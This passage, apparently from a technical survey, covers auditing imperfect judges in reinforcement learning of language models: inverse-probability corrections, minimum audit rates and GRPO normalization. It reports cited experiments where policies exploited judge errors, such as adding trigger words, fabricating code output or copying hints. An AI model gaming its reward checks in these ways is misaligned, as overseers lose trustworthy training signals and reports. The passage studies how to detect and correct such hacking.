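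If the predictor underestimates an error rate, the affected outputs get a small audit probability and a large weight. Suppose it correctly predicts a 40 percent error rate for the suspicious group, but predicts 1 in 10,000 for the other accepted outputs when the true rate is 1 in 20. The audit probability for those other outputs falls to 0.0038. They contain 20 errors per step, and about once in 13 steps an audit catches one and gives it a reward of -260. In the other steps, all 20 keep a reward of 1.

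The reward is still unbiased, but the noise rises to 5.45, nearly three times that of uniform audits. The problem is hard to notice because in about 93 percent of steps the audits find no error in this group, so the prediction looks right.

A minimum audit probability limits the damage. The averaging rule of Zrnic and Candès is the simplest way to set one. If half of the audit budget is spread evenly over all 1,000 outputs, each output has at least a 0.025 probability of being audited.

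| Audit rule | Noise if the prediction is right | Noise if it is confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Proportional to the predicted gap | 0.83 | 5.45 |
| Half uniform, half proportional | 1.11 | 1.19 |

The mixed rule gives up some of the gain from a good predictor but keeps the noise at or below 3.9 with any predictor. It also audits rejected outputs, so it stays unbiased even if the judge sometimes rejects a correct one.

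The minimum audit probability also determines how quickly audits find a new hack. If 50 outputs per step contain a hack that the predictor rates as safe, a minimum of 0.01 catches one every two steps on average. With a minimum of 0.0005, catching one would take 40 steps on average, and training would reinforce the hack during that time.

*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) used GPT-4o to label texts for political bias, politeness and misinformation, and sampled texts for human labeling in proportion to one minus GPT-4o's stated confidence. GPT-4o was often overconfident, which gave some texts a tiny chance of being sampled and often led to wide confidence intervals. On a survey of voters, where the prediction model was trained on little data, choosing which labels to collect by uncertainty was worse than choosing them uniformly at random.

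Li, Zrnic and Candès propose using the data to decide how far to trust the predictor. Their preferred rule multiplies a power of the predicted probability by a power of the uniform one, then rescales the result to fit the budget. They choose the exponent that gives the lowest variance under the worst plausible error in the predictions. In their experiments, this was essentially never worse than either uniform or uncertainty-based sampling, but they acknowledge that the result is sensitive to how large an error one considers plausible. Unlike an ordinary average, a product also leaves a probability of zero at zero, so in training the rule would still need a separate minimum probability.

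A minimum audit probability also helps if the predictor is a model that might hide errors. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, random reviews ensure that every submitted answer has at least probability ρ of being reviewed, even if the screener deliberately flags nothing.

### Adaptive human feedback for ranking models

Websites that rank chatbots must similarly choose which two models a user should compare next. Comparing closely matched models is more informative, and comparing cheap ones saves money. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines users' votes with a judge's predictions. For each user's prompt, the site draws a pair of models at random, with probabilities that may depend on all earlier votes. The method then uses the user's vote to correct the judge's prediction for that pair, weighting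 the correction by one over the probability of drawing the pair.

This weighting keeps the equation that defines the models' scores unbiased. The scores are a nonlinear solution of that equation, so they are only guaranteed to be right in large samples. Without the weights, pairs that users saw more often would count more. The site could then converge on the wrong ranking if the scoring model doesn't fit human preferences exactly, however many votes it collected.

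The method gives each pair its own judge weight, just as the two groups above had separate weights. This helps when the judge compares a particular pair poorly, or when a pair comes up rarely and its votes have large weights. A better judge also lets the site lower the minimum probability for each pair and favour cheaper comparisons. In simulations, this reduced costs by up to 53 percent at the same precision.

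But the minimum cannot shrink to zero. Sargent and colleagues prove that if the probability of drawing a pair does, no well-behaved estimate of its win rate can have an error that shrinks at the usual rate, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. The result assumes that human votes are partly random, so no judge can predict them perfectly, and that the models and users stay the same. A policy changes during training, which is a further reason to keep auditing even after the judge and expert have agreed for a long time.

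### Choosing labels without a lottery

A trainer could also request expert labels where they seem most valuable instead of choosing outputs at random. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this for mathematics problems without known answers. Its judge is a majority vote, which takes the policy's most common answer to a problem as correct and rewards every output that agrees with it. An expert label gives the true answer, which determines the rewards for all the outputs in the group.

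One measure of a label's value is the corrective advantage gap, the distance between the group's advantages under the true answer and under the majority answer. Suppose five of eight outputs agree on a wrong answer. If the other three are also wrong, the true advantages are all zero, and a label would only remove a misleading update. If the other three are all correct, the true advantages are the majority-answer advantages with their signs reversed, so the gap is twice as large as in the first case.

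This gap depends on the true answer, so their method, CARE, predicts it with two small classifiers, using features such as the policy's internal activations, the lengths of its outputs and how its answers are split. One classifier estimates whether the majority answer is right. CARE keeps the majority answers for the problems that score highest, giving them less weight where the classifier is less sure. The other classifier predicts the gap for the remaining problems, and CARE buys labels for those with the largest predicted gaps and discards the others.

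With labels for 20 percent of the problems, policies based on three sizes of Qwen3 had the following average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Rewards in training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answers only | 23.18 | 32.03 | 36.52 |
| True answers for a random 20 percent, majority for the rest | 22.86 | 32.15 | 35.46 |
| True answers where the actual gap is largest, majority for the rest | 22.76 | 34.95 | 39.51 |
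| CARE | 25.67 | 37.07 | 43.59 |
| True answers for everything | 26.69 | 41.14 | 44.59 |

Labelling problems at random barely helped, which fits the earlier result that substitution at this rate leaves 80 percent of the judge's error. CARE did even better than choosing labels by the actual gap, probably because it also discards problems with unreliable majority answers, while the method in the third row trains on all of them. The other selection methods also improved when Wang and colleagues trained only on the labelled problems. The choice of which problems to label still matters, since CARE did worse when the labelled problems were picked at random from those it classified as unreliable.

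CARE's selection does not keep the reward unbiased. Problems classified as reliable are never labeled, so wrong majority answers to them go uncorrected. Discarding problems also changes which ones the policy learns from. Problems could instead be chosen for labeling at random, using the same predictions to set the probabilities, with a minimum probability for each problem and inverse-probability weights. Wang and colleagues did not test this, so their results do not show whether the lower bias would be worth the extra noise.

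## What happens when the judge is systematically biased

The corrected reward equals the expert's score when averaged over the random choice of which outputs to audit, whatever errors the judge makes. But judge errors differ in how much harm they do without audits, how much noise correcting them adds, and whether refitting the judge to earlier audits can remove them.

At p = 0.05, the audit noise is 19 times the mean squared gap between expert and judge, even if the error that causes the gap would never have affected training. The table compares four judges, with λ = 1 and half of the outputs correct.

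| Judge's error | Effect of training on the judge alone | Audit noise | Audit noise after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every score is 0.1 too high | None | 0.19 | 0 |
| Correct outputs get 0.5 instead of 1 | Smaller updates in the same direction | 2.38 | 0 |
| 0.1 extra for every 100 words above average length | Longer outputs | 0.76 | Close to 0 |
| One wrong output in five gets 1 instead of 0 | More outputs with whatever those errors share | 1.9 | 1.58, or less if the judge learns to recognize them |

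### Offsets, scales and surface features

A constant offset of 0.1 in the judge's scores cancels within each group even without audits, so the correction only adds noise. An output's reward is R + 0.1 without an audit and R - 1.9 with one, so two equally good outputs differ by 2 if only one is audited. Subtracting the average gap found in earlier audits removes both the offset and the noise. An offset that varies between prompts also cancels within each group, but if it varies because the judge is more lenient in one language, for example, refitting requires a separate adjustment for each language.

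A judge that gives correct outputs 0.5 instead of 1 halves every centred advantage. Dividing by the group's standard deviation or using the best judge weight λ would undo this. The formula for the best λ gives 0.25/0.125 = 2, which doubles the judge's scores and closes every gap. If the scale varies between prompts, however, centred advantages from the judge alone underweight the prompts with compressed scores.

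A preference for long outputs does more harm. Suppose the judge gives a correct output 0.2 more when it is 200 words, or one standard deviation, longer than average. Training on these scores makes the policy wordier. With the correction, the longer output gets 1.2 if it isn't audited and 1.2 - 4 = -2.8 if it is. Weighted by the audit probability, these average to 1.

Refitting works well here if someone thinks to include length. The trainer regresses the gaps from earlier audits on length and subtracts the predicted preference from new scores. With 500 earlier audits and other judge errors of about 0.3, the estimated slope would typically be off by 0.007 per 100 words, compared with a true slope of 0.1. New audits correct the remaining bias on average. The fit is less reliable for outputs much longer than any that experts have checked.

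Wrongly accepted outputs are harder to fix by refitting, because the judge gives them the same score as correct ones. A smaller λ helps only slightly. A judge that learns to recognize the flaw from audited examples could remove the noise entirely, but it would not remove the noise from a new hack.

### Errors that a policy learns to exploit

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added known errors to an otherwise perfect judge. They used a variant of GRPO to train two open-weight models on sums such as 332.419 - 993.538 + 740.756, with no audits in the main runs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 500 new problems.

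| Judge's error in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the true one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
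| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly slowed training, although OLMo still finished 13.5 points behind when the judge rejected half of its correct answers. Systematic rejections did little damage because the models learned to avoid the formatting mark. In an extreme version, the judge rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by repeating English words.

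Systematic false acceptances did much more harm, and the two trigger words had very different effects. In the "Certainly" runs, the models put the word at the start and kept doing the arithmetic, but accuracy stopped improving once nearly every output contained the word, because all rewards in a group were then equal. In the "python" runs, the models wrote code and then made up its output.

To find out which errors lead to collapse, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo with about 60 three-word phrases as triggers. For each phrase, they measured how common it was before training and the average advantage that outputs containing it would have had under true rewards. Four of the runs show the pattern.

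| Trigger phrase | Share of outputs before training | Average true advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | -0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | -0.14 | 0.89 |

The last two phrases had almost the same average advantage, but the more common one spread until the model was repeating its instructions instead of answering. The rarer one disappeared, and training went about as well as with a perfect judge.

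The judge's error rate before training is therefore a poor predictor of the outcome. In another test, Egashira and colleagues made the judge accept near misses on only one side of the true answer. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the models learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

How easily a policy can trigger the judge's error also matters. When the judge accepted any output within a certain range of lengths, training usually just slowed down, because the policy had trouble producing outputs of the right length. The policy exploited the error more when the range was close to the length of its normal answers.

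Using true scores in one training step out of ten, and the faulty judge in the rest, largely repaired the runs that had levelled off. The trigger usually stayed in nearly every output, but the models learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Since the judge then accepted everything, only the steps with true scores affected the policy. The "python" run still collapsed at that rate, but not when every second step used true scores.

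This is substitution applied to whole steps. In a further test, the judge wrongly accepted outputs with the trigger only some of the time, which resembles substitution for individual outputs. Accepting them with probability 0.8 produces the same rewards as having experts audit a random 20 percent and substituting their scores. At 0.8, the "python" runs were much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 0.5, they were almost normal. Substitution can therefore work when audits are very frequent, but an audit rate of p = 0.05 corresponds to a wrong-acceptance probability of 0.95, which the experiment did not cover. The corrected reward for a wrong output with the trigger would average 0 at any audit rate, though nobody has tested it on this task.

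### When wrongly accepted outputs outnumber correct ones

As a policy learns to exploit the judge, the correction also becomes noisier. Take a judge that accepts every correct output and some wrong ones. Let c be the share of outputs that are correct and h the share that the judge wrongly accepts. The gap R - λJ is 1 - λ for correct outputs, -λ for wrongly accepted ones and 0 for the rest, so

audit noise = ((1 - p)/p) [c(1 - λ)² + hλ²].

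The bracket equals c for the audit-only reward (λ = 0) and h for the corrected reward (λ = 1). It is smallest at λ = c/(c + h), where it equals ch/(c + h). The corrected reward is therefore noisier than the audit-only reward when h exceeds c. The table shows this for three policies at p = 0.05.

| Correct, c | Wrongly accepted, h | Audit-only | Corrected, λ = 1 | Best λ | Best constant, no judge |
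|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 9.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 5.7 | 7.6 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| 0.022 | 0.972 | 0.4 | 18.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The plain correction becomes worse than the best constant even earlier, when h exceeds c(1 - c), which is 0.21 for c = 0.3. With the best λ, the judge is never worse than the constant, and the two are equal when the judge accepts everything. In the second row, the best λ is 0.43, which changes the reward of a caught output from -19 to about -8.

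The crossover for the gradient can come at a different point, because each share is weighted by its outputs' average squared gradient length. In the earlier example with two outputs, h was four times c, but the corrected reward produced the less noisy gradient.

The shares also vary between prompts. If the policy never solves a problem, c is 0, so the audit-only reward has no audit noise, but every wrongly accepted output adds noise to the corrected reward. Letting λ depend on the type of prompt would help here.

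Training on the judge alone can take a policy past the crossover. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* works out a simple case with three possible outputs (one correct, one wrongly accepted and one rejected), each with its own adjustable weight. The logarithm of h/c then changes at the rate

(1 - c - h)(h - c).

Once h exceeds c, wrongly accepted outputs gain relative to correct ones, and the plain correction becomes noisier than the audit-only reward.

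In a real model, outputs share parameters, so hacks can start gaining earlier. The paper divides the pressure towards hacks into two parts. The first can be positive or negative, depending on whether changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct outputs. The second is never negative and grows with the share of accepted outputs that are hacks, because those hacks contribute to the reward gradient.

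In a simulation with a simple policy, the first part started at -1 and the second at four times the hacks' share of accepted outputs. Hacks should therefore gain whenever their share starts above 25 percent. When it started at 10 percent, correctness kept improving. At 30 percent, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50 percent it fell from the start. The judge's average score kept rising in all three cases.

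The paper also reports a collapse with a language model, on the digit-replacement task described earlier. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning but the right final two digits. The verifier checked only those two digits, so copying the hint was enough to pass. The researchers first trained Qwen2-0.5B on examples that were 30 percent correct, 30 percent hacks and 40 percent rejected, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO on the verifier's scores. On test prompts, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the outputs, but only 2.2 percent were correct. The last row of the noise table uses these figures.

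The corrected reward pushes the policy the other way on average. In the case with three outputs, log(h/c) changes at the rate -c(1 - c + h). With c = 0.3 and h = 0.4, this is -0.33, compared with +0.03 for the judge alone. Because the rate has a factor of c, recovery is slow once correct outputs are rare, so it is much better to start audits before a collapse than after it.

### A flaw that most steps miss

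Audits may seldom find a hack before it spreads. Suppose two of the 1,000 outputs in a step have a flaw that the judge always accepts. The probability that neither gets an audit is 0.95² = 0.90, so in about nine steps out of ten, both get a reward of 1. In most of the other steps, one gets 1 and the other gets -19.

If the other outputs for the same prompt average 0.5, the flawed output's reward is 0.5 above that average without an audit and 19.5 below it with one. Most updates therefore reinforce the flaw, and an occasional large one discourages it. The average difference is 0.95 × 0.5 - 0.05 × 19.5 = -0.5, the same as if experts audited every output.

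Over many steps, the average update matters more than the typical one, if each step changes the policy only slightly. If the policy did not change for 1,000 steps, it would produce 2,000 flawed outputs, and audits would catch about 100 of them, give or take 10. The flawed outputs' average reward would then typically be within 0.1 of zero. But over ten steps, there is a 36 percent chance that audits catch none of the 20 flawed outputs.

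Audits take about ten steps on average to first catch the flaw, but there is a 5 percent chance that they take more than 29. If the flaw spreads in the meantime, audits find it faster. Once it appears in 2 percent of outputs, they catch at least one instance in 64 percent of steps. The danger is that, if the learning rate is too high, the flaw takes over before audits first catch it. When Egashira and colleagues made the judge accept approximate answers, it was accepting nearly all wrong answers by about step 50. That error was easy to exploit, so it probably took over faster than most would.

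A rare flaw may also disappear without any audits, as "let me verify" did, although that phrase was about 30 times as common as the flaw in this example. If the flaw persists, its average reward is the same as that of any other wrong output, so the correction favours correct outputs over it but doesn't penalise it more than other errors. The calculation also requires the full -19 to reach the policy, because shrinking the rare penalty without shrinking the frequent rewards brings back some of the bias.

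### What the judge's scores cannot reveal

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that no method using only the judge's scores and the training logs can guarantee fewer wrongly accepted outputs without losing correct ones. This limits attempts to find hacks from that data alone, which would be cheaper than expert audits.

The proof compares two tasks with the same outputs and the same judge scores. In the first, the running example, the judge accepts 600 outputs, of which 500 are correct and 100 are wrong. In the second, those 500 are wrong and the 100 are correct. If both runs make the same random choices, their logs and updates are identical, no matter how many scores are collected from the judge. An update that makes the 100 less likely and the 500 no less likely is therefore right for the first task but wrong for the second.

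The same argument applies to refitting the judge to its own scores and to penalties that keep the policy close to a reference model. Such a penalty limits how much the share of hacks can change, but doesn't determine whether it goes up or down. For example, if the average KL divergence from the reference model is 0.02, the share can't differ from the reference model's by more than √(0.02/2) = 0.1.

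This limits what can be guaranteed, but a method may still work on a particular task. Someone who knows that a correct solution never rewrites its own tests can rule out the second task without audits. When nobody has such knowledge, audits provide it.

Projected audit correction, the paper's own method, takes ∇h (the direction that makes hacks more likely), removes the part that lies along the judge's gradient, and subtracts a multiple of the rest. The correction therefore does not change how fast the accepted share, c + h, is growing at that moment, so any reduction in h becomes an equal increase in c.

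When the judge accepts every correct output, the corrected reward's expected update is the judge's gradient minus ∇h. One of the paper's comparison methods subtracts 6∇h instead, which is equivalent to giving hacks an expert score of 1 - 6 = -5.

In one simulation, the policy starts with equal shares of correct outputs, hacks and rejected outputs, and the correct outputs and hacks share a strong feature. The paper did not test the corrected reward in this simulation, but the starting gradients show the initial effects of that reward and the other methods.

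| Update | Initial rate of change in c | Initial rate of change in h |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | +0.36 | +0.44 |
| Corrected reward, R = 0 for hacks | +0.27 | +0.09 |
| R = -5 for hacks | -0.17 | -1.65 |
| Projected audit correction, strength 6 | +1.02 | -0.22 |

With the corrected reward, hacks still become slightly more common at first, because training the policy to be correct here also strengthens the feature that hacks share. The score of -5 reduces hacks but also reduces correct outputs, which is a drawback of a very low R. The projected correction increases c and reduces h. The sizes of these changes are not directly comparable, because the projected update is about four times as long as the corrected reward's. For an update of a given length, the corrected reward increases c fastest.

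In the language-model experiment, the projected correction prevented the collapse even when experts audited only a quarter of the accepted outputs. That is still a high audit rate, giving weights of only 4, so these results do not show how well the method works when the weights are 20.

### Corrections based on error rates

Another approach estimates how often the judge makes each kind of mistake and adjusts all its scores accordingly. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, use the reward

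(J - α)/(1 - α - β),

where α is the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts and β is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. This is the error-rate shortcut from earlier sections, applied to individual rewards.

In the running example, the judge accepts 100 of 500 wrong outputs and never rejects a correct one, so α is 0.2 and β is 0. Accepted outputs get a reward of (1 - 0.2)/0.8 = 1, and rejected outputs get -0.2/0.8 = -0.25. If every wrong output had the same 20 percent chance of acceptance, its average reward would be 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (-0.25) = 0, as it should be. But if the judge accepts exactly the wrong outputs with a particular flaw, each of those gets 1, the same reward as a correct output, while every other wrong output gets -0.25, even though the average over all wrong outputs is still 0.

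| Kind of output | Number | Judge's score | Error-rate correction | Corrected reward, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | 500 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong with the flaw, accepted | 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong without the flaw, rejected | 400 | 0 | -0.25 | 0 |
| Mean reward | | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both corrections give the right mean reward, but the error-rate correction still rewards the flaw as much as a correct answer, because it only shifts and scales the judge's scores. Centring the rewards removes the shift and leaves every advantage 1.25 times as large. Dividing by the standard deviation then removes the factor of 1.25.

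Cai and colleagues propose a second version that needs only β. It gives accepted outputs a weight of β and rejected outputs a weight of β - 1. These weights are the judge's score minus a constant, so with centred advantages the update is the same as without the correction.

Cai and colleagues added random errors to true rewards, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, and report that both versions recovered most of the lost performance. This is puzzling for the first version, because the group normalization they describe would cancel the correction almost exactly. When they varied the value of α used in that version, the average score was 30.1 for 0, 26.9 for 0.05, 31.1 for the true value of 0.1, 26.9 for 0.15 and 29.6 for 0.2. This irregular pattern looks more like variation between runs than an effect of α, and the reported gains may have the same cause.

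Cai and colleagues acknowledge that errors which depend on an output's content violate their assumptions, and they found such errors in practice. A language-model judge wrongly accepted 168 of 500 answers to mathematics problems. One of these answers miscopied the sum in the question and then gave a row of empty answer boxes, which a policy could easily learn to produce.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, allow the error rates to differ between prompts. They prove that random errors weaken the training signal and lower the accuracy a policy eventually reaches when a fixed penalty keeps it near its starting point. For example, if half the outputs are correct and the judge accepts a random 20 percent of the wrong ones, the average difference in normalized advantage between correct and wrong outputs falls from 2 to 1.63. Their correction, using error rates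 estimated for real reward models, improved accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming.

Rates that vary by prompt are the same for every output in a group. Correcting for them can change how much a prompt influences training, but it can't rank a correct answer above a wrong one that got the same score. That would require different rates for outputs with and without the flaw, so someone would first have to know what the flaw looks like.

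## Putting the correction into group-based training

GRPO turns a group's rewards into advantages before it updates the policy, so a trainer can correct either the rewards or the advantages. Correcting the rewards matches a full expert audit on average only if the trainer centres the advantages without dividing by the group's standard deviation. Correcting the advantages works with or without the division, but experts then have to check whole groups.

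### Correcting the rewards

Take a group of eight outputs from the running example: four correct, one wrongly accepted and three rejected. Without an audit, the wrongly accepted output has a reward of 1 and the group mean is 0.625, so its centred advantage is +0.375. If an audit catches it, its reward is -19, the group mean falls to -1.875 and its advantage is -17.125. The average is

0.95 × 0.375 - 0.05 × 17.125 = -0.5,

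which is what a full audit would give it.

Dividing by the standard deviation breaks this. The output then has an advantage of +0.72 when it isn't caught and -2.47 when it is, for an average of +0.57. A full audit would give -0.94. So training still pushes the policy towards this output, nearly as hard as it would with no audits.

This happens because the reward of -19 also enters the standard deviation, raising it from 0.52 to 6.94. Li and colleagues prove that no normalized advantage in a group of K outputs can fall below -(K - 1)/√K, however low the reward. For eight outputs, the limit is -2.47. To bring the average down to -0.94, the caught output would need an advantage of -32.5.

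The inflated standard deviation also distorts the rest of the group. Without an audit, the correct outputs get +0.72 and the rejected ones get -1.21. When an audit catches the fifth output, the correct outputs get +0.41 and the rejected ones get +0.27, so the update reinforces the three rejected outputs about two-thirds as strongly as the correct ones.

Li and colleagues work through a case with more hacks, using their Countdown-Code rewards. In a group of eight outputs, four are hacks with a judge reward of 1.2 and four are failures with a judge reward of 0.2. Each hack has a 28 percent chance of being audited, and an audited hack gets -5.94, so a hack's expected reward is -0.8. If audits catch one of the four hacks, its normalized advantage is only -2.42, while the three uncaught hacks get +0.59 each and the failures get +0.17 each.

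To measure the total effect, which we can call the push on hacks, they add up the advantages of all the hacks in a group and divide by the group size. A positive push means the update favours hacks. The table gives the push for each number of caught hacks.

| Hacks caught | Probability | Push on hacks, centred | Push on hacks, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | +0.25 | +0.47 |
| 1 | 42% | -0.20 | -0.08 |
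| 2 | 24% | -0.64 | -0.21 |
| 3 | 6% | -1.09 | -0.33 |
| 4 | 1% | -1.54 | -0.47 |
| Average | | -0.25 | +0.016 |
| Full audit | | -0.25 | -0.468 |

In the centred column, every additional caught hack lowers the push by the same amount, so the average is correct. In the normalized column, the first caught hack accounts for most of the drop, so the average is close to zero when it should be -0.468. Li and colleagues also prove that as the audit probability shrinks, the normalized average approaches its value without audits, which is +0.468 here.

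*PAIR* (2026) has the same problem. It allocates a training run's sampled outputs adaptively and uses inverse-probability weights to correct for the uneven sampling. But the numerator and denominator of a normalized advantage depend on the same random rewards, so the average of the ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. Its experiments with centred advantages therefore test the theorem, while those with normalized advantages only test how well the method carries over in practice.

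### When the outputs in a group share their luck

With normalized advantages, it also matters whether random events affect the outputs in a group separately or together. *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates* (Gupta, 2026) shows this for tool results that a training system stores and reuses. Suppose one action depends on a tool result that is worth 3 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, and the alternative is always worth 1. The first action is better on average, at 1.2. But if every output in the group that takes it reuses the same result, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the win or loss. The first action loses 60 percent of the time, so the expected update favours the worse action. In Gupta's model, subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation keeps the expected update in the right direction.

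Auditing whole groups at random has the same problem if the trainer corrects the rewards. In a group of four hacks and four failures, each hack gets +0.94 if there is no audit and -0.94 if experts check the whole group. A reward of -19 has the same effect as a reward of -1, so the weight 1/p disappears. With an audit probability of 0.28, the push on hacks averages +0.206, which is worse than the +0.016 from separate draws.

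Separate audits don't always do better than whole-group audits, though. Li and colleagues compare the two in a group of 16 LeetCode outputs with eight hacks, two correct outputs and an audit probability of 0.4. With a fixed penalty of -11.5, the push is -0.149 for separate audits and +0.033 for whole-group audits. With a milder reward of 0 for caught hacks, it is +0.132 for separate audits and +0.116 for whole-group audits. In training with the heavy penalty, separate audits ended with 39 and 32 points less hacking than whole-group audits in two seeds. With centred advantages, both kinds of audit would have the same expected update.

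### Correcting the advantages

The alternative is to apply the lottery after the division. Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman proposed this in an October 2026 blog post, *Audit the group, not the patch*, which Li and colleagues describe and build on.

For each output in a group, let A_J be its advantage computed from the judge's scores, and A_R its advantage if experts had checked the whole group. Both can include the division. The group enters the audit with probability q, and Z is 1 if it does and 0 if not. The corrected advantage is

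A_J + (Z/q)(A_R - A_J).

This is the corrected reward's formula with advantages in place of scores and a group in place of an output. The proof is also the same. Once the policy has written its outputs, A_J and A_R are fixed numbers, and Z/q averages 1, so

E[A_J + (Z/q)(A_R - A_J)] = A_J + (A_R - A_J) = A_R.

The standard deviation no longer causes trouble because the code computes it separately for the judge's scores and the expert's, without any factor of 1/q in either. Z has variance q(1 - q), so the variance of the corrected advantage is

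((1 - q)/q) (A_R - A_J)².

In the group with one wrongly accepted output and q = 0.05, that output's advantage is +0.72 from the judge and -0.94 from the expert. An audit therefore changes its advantage to 0.72 - 20 × 1.66 = -32.5, the value that correcting the reward could not produce. In the group of four hacks and four failures with q = 0.28, an audited hack gets -5.75. Averaged over whether it is audited, a hack's advantage is the correct -0.94, with a standard deviation of 3.

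The correction also changes the advantages of outputs that the judge scored correctly. In the group with one wrongly accepted output, an audit raises the advantage of the three rejected outputs from -1.21 to +4.24. Their advantage averages -0.94 over many audits, but that one update reinforces the rejected outputs.

Experts have to check every accepted output in a chosen group, because A_R depends on all of those outputs' scores. They also have to check the rejected ones if the judge might have rejected a correct output. If the training code normalized the corrected advantages again, the second division would bring the original bias back. Subtracting the group mean again changes nothing, because the corrected advantages already sum to zero.

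According to Li and colleagues, Sakib and colleagues measured the noise of such corrections on fixed records of coding agents, without training a policy.

### Judge errors that a group shares

The outputs in a group answer the same prompt, so they are likely to fool a judge together. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this on 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems, written by Qwen2.5-1.5B and scored by rule-based answer checkers. The correlation between the errors of two answers in the same group was 0.53. By a standard formula from survey sampling, eight answers then carry as much information about the checker's errors as

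8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7

independent ones.

The correlation varied a lot with the form of the answer. It was about zero for answers with units or percent signs, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. A partial run with a compressed 7B model gave an overall correlation of 0.66.

These figures probably overstate how correlated the errors are within a given prompt. If some prompts have higher error rates than others, pooling them produces a correlation even when the errors within each prompt are independent, and Xin does not separate this effect from correlation within prompts. Xin also computed the correlation from the checkers' verdicts and reference answers rather than from the study's human labels, which makes it hard to tell a checker's mistakes from the policy's.

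Shared errors don't bias either correction, because neither proof requires the judge's errors to be independent. But they make whole-group audits less useful for learning about the judge, which matters when refitting it or tuning λ. If Xin's figure applied, 40 expert checks in five complete groups would measure the judge's overall error rate about as precisely as eight or nine checks spread over different prompts.

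They also affect how much noise each correction adds. Suppose all eight outputs for a prompt are wrong and the judge accepts them all. The judge's and the expert's advantages are then all zero, so correcting the advantages adds no noise. Correcting the rewards does add noise, because if the expert audits only one of the eight, that output's centred advantage is -17.5 and the other seven get +2.5 each, although none is better than another.

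### The setup of the training runs

Li and colleagues tested both corrections by training language models in the two environments from the first section. Their expert check was an exact automated test, which they also ran on every training output to measure hacking.

| | LeetCode | Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B, training a small set of added weights | Qwen2.5-3B, training all weights |
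| Outputs per step | 16 prompts × 16 | 32 prompts × 8 |
| Judge's reward for a pass | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Judge's reward for a well-formed failure | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Target reward for a hack | -2.5 | -0.8 |
| Audited share of accepted outputs | 33% | 28% |
| Hacks at the start | 24.2% | 25.4% |

Each run lasted 40 steps and started from a checkpoint that had already learned to hack. "Late hacking" is the share of hacks in the last ten steps. Before running a comparison, Li and colleagues committed its methods, main metric and decision rule to version control. The main comparisons used three random seeds, but many of the others used only one.

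One of their methods, per-item IPW (inverse-propensity weighting), is the corrected reward under a different name. IPW usually means the audit-only reward, but their version adds the weighted correction to the judge's reward. Its target is the penalty of -0.8 rather than the failure reward of 0.2, so the gap between J and R is 2 instead of 1 and the audit noise is four times as large.

If all the accepted outputs in a group are hacks and get the failure reward, every output has the same reward and the group has no effect on the policy. The penalty prevents this by giving hacks less than the failure reward. If the penalty is as far below the failure reward as a pass is above it, it reverses every advantage, and the group pushes the policy away from hacks as strongly as it would have pushed the policy towards them if they had been rewarded as passes.

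Li and colleagues' own method audits whole groups, starting with those where the fewest outputs passed the judge. If k of the K outputs pass and the others get the failure reward, the normalized advantage of each pass is

√[(K - 1)(K - k)/(K k)].

In a group of 16, the advantage is 3.75 for a single passing response, 0.97 for each of eight and 0.25 for each of 15. A hack therefore gets the strongest reinforcement when few other responses in its group pass, and catching it then changes the update most. The method audits a step's groups in order, from fewest passes to most, until the budget runs out. Caught hacks get the penalty without any weighting.

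This rule is biased because hacks in groups with many passes usually keep their full reward. Li and colleagues prove that it makes the push on hacks as negative as possible among methods that audit whole groups, choose them by number of passes and use a fixed penalty. The proof assumes that an expert label is no more useful in groups with more passes. In their 144 tests on saved checkpoints, the rule matched the best method of this kind in 123 and came very close in the rest.

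### Which methods stopped the hacking

In LeetCode, audits at random with a fixed penalty failed, whether they covered single outputs or whole groups.

| Method in LeetCode | Late hacking by seed |
|---|---|
| No audits (one seed) | 53.4% |
| Single outputs at random, fixed penalty | 45.6%, 49.9%, 55.8% |
| Whole groups at random, fixed penalty | 36.3%, 51.7%, 45.0% |
| Fewest passes first, fixed penalty | 0.1%, 0.0%, 0.2% |
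| Corrected advantages, whole groups at random | 0.1%, 3.4%, 0.2% |
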